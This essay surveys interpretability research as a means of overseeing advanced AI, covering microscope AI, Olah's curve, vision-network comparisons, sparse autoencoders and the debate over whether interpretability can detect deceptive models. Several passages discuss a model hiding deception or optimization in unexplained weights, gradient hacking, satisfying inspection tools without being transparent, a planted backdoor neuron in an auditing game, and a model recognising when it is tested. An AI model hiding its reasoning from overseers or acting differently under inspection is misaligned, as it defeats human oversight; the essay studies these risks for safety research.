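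Performance was "perhaps the biggest question mark" for microscope AI. It can't control a robot's hand, and it doesn't help with large numbers of small decisions. If a bank had to decide on 50,000 loan applications a day, an agent could handle them as they arrived. A person who had studied the model would need about 520 working days to get through one day's applications, even at only five minutes each.

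When there are only a few important decisions to make, people can spend much longer on each one. A company considering whether to build a factory can have several people study the question for a month. Hubinger thought microscopes had a good chance of being competitive if people mainly wanted advanced AI for decisions like these, and gave running companies and doing AI research as examples. People might even pay extra for a human decision-maker, who could find it easier to negotiate with other people. He also suggested that the knowledge from a microscope could help people safely build other systems to do the work that a microscope can't.

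### What people got from AI instead

Neither condition had been met by the end of 2026. The leading AI systems were agents, and several companies were competing closely to build them. Agents were also increasingly doing AI research, one of Hubinger's examples of work that might suit microscope AI.

The best-known scientific results also came from models' outputs. For example, RFdiffusion, published in 2023, generates the shapes of new proteins. ProteinMPNN supplied amino acid sequences to fit those shapes, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts how a protein folds, helped to choose candidates. Researchers could test these to find the ones that worked, without knowing what RFdiffusion had learned about proteins.

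In mathematics, a model's output can provide understanding as well as an answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians can learn from a proof without having to trust the model that wrote it.

Carter and Nielsen contrasted a computer that gives answers like an oracle with one that helps people think in new ways. A model that writes out a good proof does both, and nobody has to find the relevant neurons first. This weakens the case for microscope AI, a point that people debating speed and cost largely missed.

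A microscope would have a clearer advantage where people can't easily check an output and where a model might shape its explanation to influence them. Many of the important decisions Hubinger had in mind are like this. A company's strategy, for example, may take years to show results. But people would also have to check what they read from a network, since it might be only a pattern in the training data. The mouse and chess studies could test their findings by showing a mouse a new picture or giving a grandmaster a new puzzle.

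## Whether the methods could cover a whole network and reach larger ones

By 2020, researchers could explain parts of one fairly small vision network. Auditing and microscope AI both depended on extending this work in two ways. The methods would have to work on much larger networks, many of which would handle language or choose actions. They would also have to explain nearly all of a network for an overseer of advanced AI to be sure of missing nothing.

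### Olah's curve

People might expect networks to become steadily harder to understand as they get stronger. Chris Olah expected a more uneven path, which Hubinger presented in 2019 as a graph of interpretability against model strength. It has four stages:

1. Very simple models are easy to understand. In linear regression, for example, each input has one coefficient, and anyone can read off how much that input matters.
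2. Somewhat stronger models are confusing. Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled ones that only roughly fit.
3. As models get stronger still, their concepts become clearer, up to about human-level performance.
4. Beyond that point, the concepts stay crisp but become more and more alien to people.

A reader asked where on the curve to put AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go. Olah said he could only speculate, but supposed it had abstractions that human players don't have. He hoped people could still understand them with effort. He pictured the last stage as a series of ideas that are extremely useful once absorbed but take more and more work to absorb.

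If the curve is right, interpretability should remain useful up to AGI, though perhaps not far beyond it. Hubinger suspected that the decline at the end came from assuming a human inspector. An "amplified" overseer, a person helped by AI systems, might keep up.

The evidence for the curve was thin. Olah had found InceptionV1 easier to read than AlexNet, an older and weaker network. He later described such observations as qualitative and unsystematic, and offered other explanations for them. Networks that overfit (memorize their training examples) may learn less meaningful features, and ImageNet may be hard enough to limit overfitting. Networks may also differ in how much they use superposition, which would make some look clearer than others even if their concepts were equally good. *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a forum post about whether the confusing stage exists in language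 models, calls the diagram "vague intuition".

### Nine vision networks compared

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether stronger networks are easier to interpret by comparing nine that differed in size, design, training method and amount of data. The largest had 89 million weights, about 13 times as many as InceptionV1, the oldest and smallest. Some had learned from 400 million images instead of about 1 million.

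The researchers picked 84 neurons or similar units at random from each network. They used the task from Borowski's experiments, in which people study reference images and then choose which of two new photographs activates the unit more strongly. About 30 people judged each unit. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

When the reference images were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. No network was easier to understand than InceptionV1, and the newest designs were slightly harder. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from roughly 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones weren't easier to understand. When the reference images were feature visualizations, people's scores tended to be lower for the more accurate networks.

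The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new photographs came from the top and bottom of each unit's range. The researchers repeated the test on two of the networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile. Scores dropped sharply, to near chance with feature visualizations. An inspector needs to understand these ordinary activations too, since a network uses them all the time.

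The study is evidence against the third stage of the curve, but it isn't conclusive. It didn't include AlexNet, so it couldn't check the comparison Olah had started from. A defender of the curve could also argue that all nine networks were already near the top of it, which would be hard to refute because the graph has no units for strength. The researchers tested individual units, so they could have missed features that became clearer while spreading over more neurons.

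*Capability ≠ Interpretability* addresses that last possibility by using sparse autoencoders to extract features from six newer vision networks. Two had learned from labeled photographs, and the other four were foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Participants clicked where they thought a feature would respond in a new image. On a scale where 50 means chance, the median score was 86 for the larger network trained on labels and between 71 and 80 for the foundation models, which were about the same size.

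Across the six networks, the researchers found no significant link between how readable the features were and how well the network performed on three visual tasks, though with so few networks they could easily have missed a weak one. They suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people, which would fit the last stage of Olah's curve. Their other results suggest a simpler explanation, because features that respond to a small area of an image were much easier to understand, and foundation models tend to have more diffuse ones. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, was among the most readable of the four, so readability may depend more on how developers train a network than on how well it performs.

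People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, although that network had the lowest score on the clicking task.

The researchers also found a flaw in the task with two photographs. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the range, which should have left participants guessing. But participants were still right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, apparently by ruling out the photograph that looked more like the weakly activating images. The 2023 study had scored these networks at 83% and 80%. The first network's score was therefore about 23 points above its new baseline, and the second's was about 27 points above. This makes small differences between networks in the 2023 study unreliable, though neither study found that stronger networks were clearly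 easier to interpret.

### From vision to language

A standard response to Olah's optimism was that his approach would fail on models with some property that his vision models lacked, such as language, planning, training by reward or sheer size. He thought this was a reasonable concern, more so for some properties than for others, and accepted that the work might stop making progress. But he thought that nobody in 2013 had expected so much progress on vision models, and that many people had considered it impossible to really understand them. He worried that critics were raising their standards as the work advanced.

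This is a good reason to distrust confident pessimism, but success on one kind of network is weak evidence that the methods will work on another. Olah's first three years or so included many false starts, and he said he was probably driven more by the beauty of the partial answers than by optimism.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* offers a more general reason for hope: neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Researchers can record every activation and repeat an experiment exactly, and neuroscientists can do neither with a brain. But nobody designed what a network has learned, which is what inspectors need to understand.

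After leaving OpenAI to found Anthropic, Olah and Dario Amodei tested the methods on language models. By Amodei's account, the team soon found mechanisms for copying text and continuing patterns, as well as some neurons with clear meanings. But the vast majority of neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts, which blocked progress for a while.

The critics were therefore largely right about reading single neurons, which had worked unusually well on InceptionV1. The broader claim that networks represent features as directions held up better, because sparse autoencoders later found directions in language models that people could interpret. Amodei describes one that responds to genres of music that express discontent.

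### What the other 5% might hide

In 2020, Hubinger posted a summary of *Zoom In* on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. A commenter worried that people would become very good at telling stories about what 95% of a network's weights do, while something important, such as a mesa-optimizer or deception, stayed hidden in the other 5%.

In InceptionV1, 5% of the weights is about 340,000, and a fault can involve far fewer. In the invented round of the auditing game, the attacker rewrote a single neuron to make the network label pictures of a dog and a cat as rifles. An inspector who had explained 99.9% of the network's 10,000 neurons would have ten left, and the rewritten one could be among them. The unexplained part also consists of whatever people found hardest to explain, rather than a random sample, so it may well include the strangest mechanisms.

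MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), the last part of a series by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant about agents that are part of the world they reason about, proposed a way around the problem. If researchers understood the algorithms in 95% of a network, they could rewrite those as a new program and leave out the rest. The new program would be completely transparent, whatever the other 5% had contained, but it might perform much worse. A large loss in performance would also suggest that the researchers hadn't understood the network very well.

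This would work well for the rifle rule. Nobody would need to find the rewritten neuron, since it would never get into the new program, and accuracy would barely change. It would work less well if the hidden mechanism was useful as well as dangerous. A network that planned ahead might lose much of its ability without the part that did the planning, and developers would have a strong reason to keep using the original.

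Another commenter hoped that once researchers knew what makes readable circuits form, they could train networks to have more of them and raise the 95% to 99.9%.

Hubinger doubted that something as large as optimization or deception would end up by chance in the 5% of a model that overseers did not understand. He thought the model would have to be hiding it deliberately, for example through gradient hacking. If so, understanding 95% could be enough if overseers used their tools during training to enforce a condition such as myopia, so that the model never started to hide anything. A model might still learn to satisfy the tools without being transparent, but he expected this to be much easier to deal with than deliberate concealment.

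A reply to Hubinger cited the work of Ilyas and colleagues on patterns that people can't see. It suggested that things in networks are hidden from people by default, and that the open question was whether something big could be hidden this way. A network might carry out a simple step-by-step procedure in a form that was very hard to untangle. Hubinger had said he was only hypothesizing, and nobody in the exchange had an example of a hidden optimizer to examine.

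Someone else asked what it would mean to interpret Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid turns on or off depending on its neighbors. Predicting what one square will do next is trivial, but there is no obvious way to find out whether it will be on after a million steps without running the game. Similarly, an inspector might understand every weight in a network and still not know how it will behave.

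Others answered that a trained network reflects the real world, which is full of repeated structures such as trees and cars. Even Conway's Game of Life has many stable patterns that make its future states much faster to predict. This gives some reason to expect that people can understand much of a network, though not necessarily all of it, at a higher level than its weights.

A commenter on Hubinger's 2019 post raised a related concern about Olah's hope of translating a network into code as long as the Linux kernel. The commenter noted that a large body of code is usually very hard to secure if nobody built security into it from the start. An overseer who had explained the whole network would still have to audit the explanation.

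### The hours it would take

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues asked what people might discover if they were willing to spend thousands of hours tracing a network's neurons and connections. Olah thought that with enough effort, people could inspect every neuron. At an hour each, the 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1 would take one person about five years of full-time work. An hour is optimistic for difficult neurons, since the team had spent months on the ten curve detectors alone.

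Even checking people's understanding is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running their two-photograph task on all of InceptionV1, which has about 7,000 units by their count, would take more than 200,000 answers and cost around $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with an automated measure that agrees well with human results. According to *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, the 2024 paper showed that networks differ mainly in how many extremely unclear units they have. An auditor would most likely leave these units unexplained.

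Covering a whole network is a far larger task for language models. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Amodei describes as a medium-sized commercial model. A person who spent one minute on each feature would need about 250 years of full-time work. Anthropic therefore had an AI system identify and label the features, a method called autointerpretability.

Somebody then has to check the labels. A common test is whether another AI system can use a label to predict when the feature will be active, but a good score may not mean the label is good. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) looks at structural shortcuts in the test data that could let a scorer do well while ignoring the explanation.

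Hubinger's amplified overseer would depend on this kind of help for much more than labeling. The human could check only a tiny sample of the AI assistant's work, so a mistake or deliberate omission might go unnoticed. Automation solves the problem of how many hours people would have to spend, but the assistant has to be trustworthy too.

### How much sparse autoencoders leave out

Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be at most 3% of the total, and probably less because Sonnet isn't a small model.

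Researchers can measure how much the model depends on what the autoencoder left out, though they cannot count the missing features directly. They replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and run the rest of the model as usual. This resembles the test from the 2020 exchange, in which researchers would keep only the part of the network they understood and see how much worse it performed.

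The usual measure of performance is the loss $L$, which is higher when the model is worse at predicting the next word. Researchers sometimes report the share of the loss that the reconstruction recovers:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 10.0 if the researchers remove the layer's activations and to 2.2 if they use the reconstruction instead. The loss recovered is $7.8/8.0$, or 97.5%. The remaining 0.2 can still be a large gap, because the loss of a large language model falls slowly as developers spend more computing power on training. If it takes ten times as much computing power to get from 2.2 to 2.0, the model with the reconstruction is only as good as one trained with a tenth of the original amount.

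OpenAI reported a loss of about this size in 2024. When its researchers passed GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model performed like one trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power used for GPT-4. By the standard of the 2020 reply, this is a large gap in understanding.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In a discussion on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a page of short posts by an interpretability researcher, one participant pointed out that converting a change in loss into computing power is hard because it requires knowing how the loss of comparable models falls with training. The participant guessed that autoencoders could be useful even with a big gap, and wanted to judge them by how much they helped with other tasks. Another measure was whether people could state exactly when each feature becomes active, since an autoencoder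 might reconstruct a layer very well with features that nobody can explain.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, lists several problems with the features themselves. Some never become active, and others are duplicates. One feature can also absorb part of another. For example, a feature for animals might stay off when the text is about dogs because a separate dog feature has taken over that case. An inspector who trusted the label "animals" would then wrongly expect the feature to cover dogs.

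Retraining the autoencoder from a different random starting point can also change the features. *The Story So Far*, a commentator's history of the field, describes a similar problem in which different teams' maps of the same model disagreed. This makes coverage hard even to define, because an overseer could examine every feature in one autoencoder's list, and a second autoencoder trained on the same layer could still produce a different list.

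### Following the steps of a computation

A list of features doesn't show how the model uses them. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers addressed this with attribution graphs. To build one, they replace parts of the model with more readable features, add error terms for what those features miss, and trace which features contributed to the answer on a particular prompt. Amodei gives the example of asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with a "capital" feature to produce "Austin".

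Lindsey and colleagues, who used this method to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, said it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they had explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Each graph covers just one prompt, but an overseer wants to know how the model will behave on prompts nobody has written. Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits, and researchers had found a small number of them, mostly by hand.

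Other researchers tried to make the network itself easier to read, much as the commenter in 2020 had hoped. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron has few connections. For narrow tasks, they found small circuits that people could follow. However, making the weights sparser made the models less capable, and the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than leading systems have.

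*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) questions whether, even in these sparse models, the circuits left after pruning show how the model works. The same doubt had arisen earlier, when some pruned vision circuits scored higher than the full network.

### The dispute over full understanding

In 2025, Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. He compared it to an MRI scan. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei was less sure there was enough time, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

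Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind working on mechanistic interpretability (the current name for the study of networks' internal mechanisms), once held a similar view. The argument was that a deceptive AI could easily fake good behavior but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) replied that this held behavioral tests and interpretability to different standards, because people rightly pointed out that behavioral tests can fail but assumed that interpretability had no equally serious problems. He argued that superposition and errors in the best available tools would make very confident conclusions impossible, even if models never tried to hide their thoughts.

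Nanda objected that an overseer who finds no sign of deception can't easily show that there is none. He asked whether people would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure they hadn't missed it.

One reader answered, much like the 2020 reply about rewriting the network, that anyone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest. Others in the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* thought this was a long way off. One said that even for tiny parts of a model, no explanation had accounted for more than about 20–50% of what the part did. Another warned that an autoencoder's reconstruction could "smuggle in" information that people hadn't understood, for example in the exact strengths of the features. If so, the comparison with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power may overstate how much researchers understood. The same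 commenter worried about what could emerge from combining many small rules that each made sense individually.

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate from December 2023, one participant said that interpretability work at the time failed to explain much of the models' performance. The participant also saw no plausible account of how it would solve core problems such as auditing for deception.

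Amodei and Nanda disagreed partly because they had different standards in mind. Amodei wanted a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. Nanda suggested that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A tool that caught nine out of ten faults could meet Anthropic's goal and still fall far short of the reliability Nanda described. It would also give developers much of the second chance that Olah had wanted from auditing.

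Nanda made a large exception to his forecast for future AI systems, which might do the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research and could perhaps inspect every feature of an autoencoder in detail. He didn't feel able to predict the results. Otherwise, he expected interpretability to be one of several layers of defense, alongside methods such as reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

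Later that year, his team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team would instead pick tasks that stood in for concrete safety goals and measure whether its methods helped on current models. He cited Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could tell when it was being tested. Researchers there got better results from simple steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations, than from more complex methods.

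On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", the simple classifiers that McGrath and colleagues had used on AlphaZero. The host, Robert Wiblin, reported in his introduction Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead".

Some researchers still pursue complete understanding. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues count it and the pragmatic approach as two of six current research directions. They also say it is unclear whether today's methods can deal with the most serious failures that behavioral tests miss.
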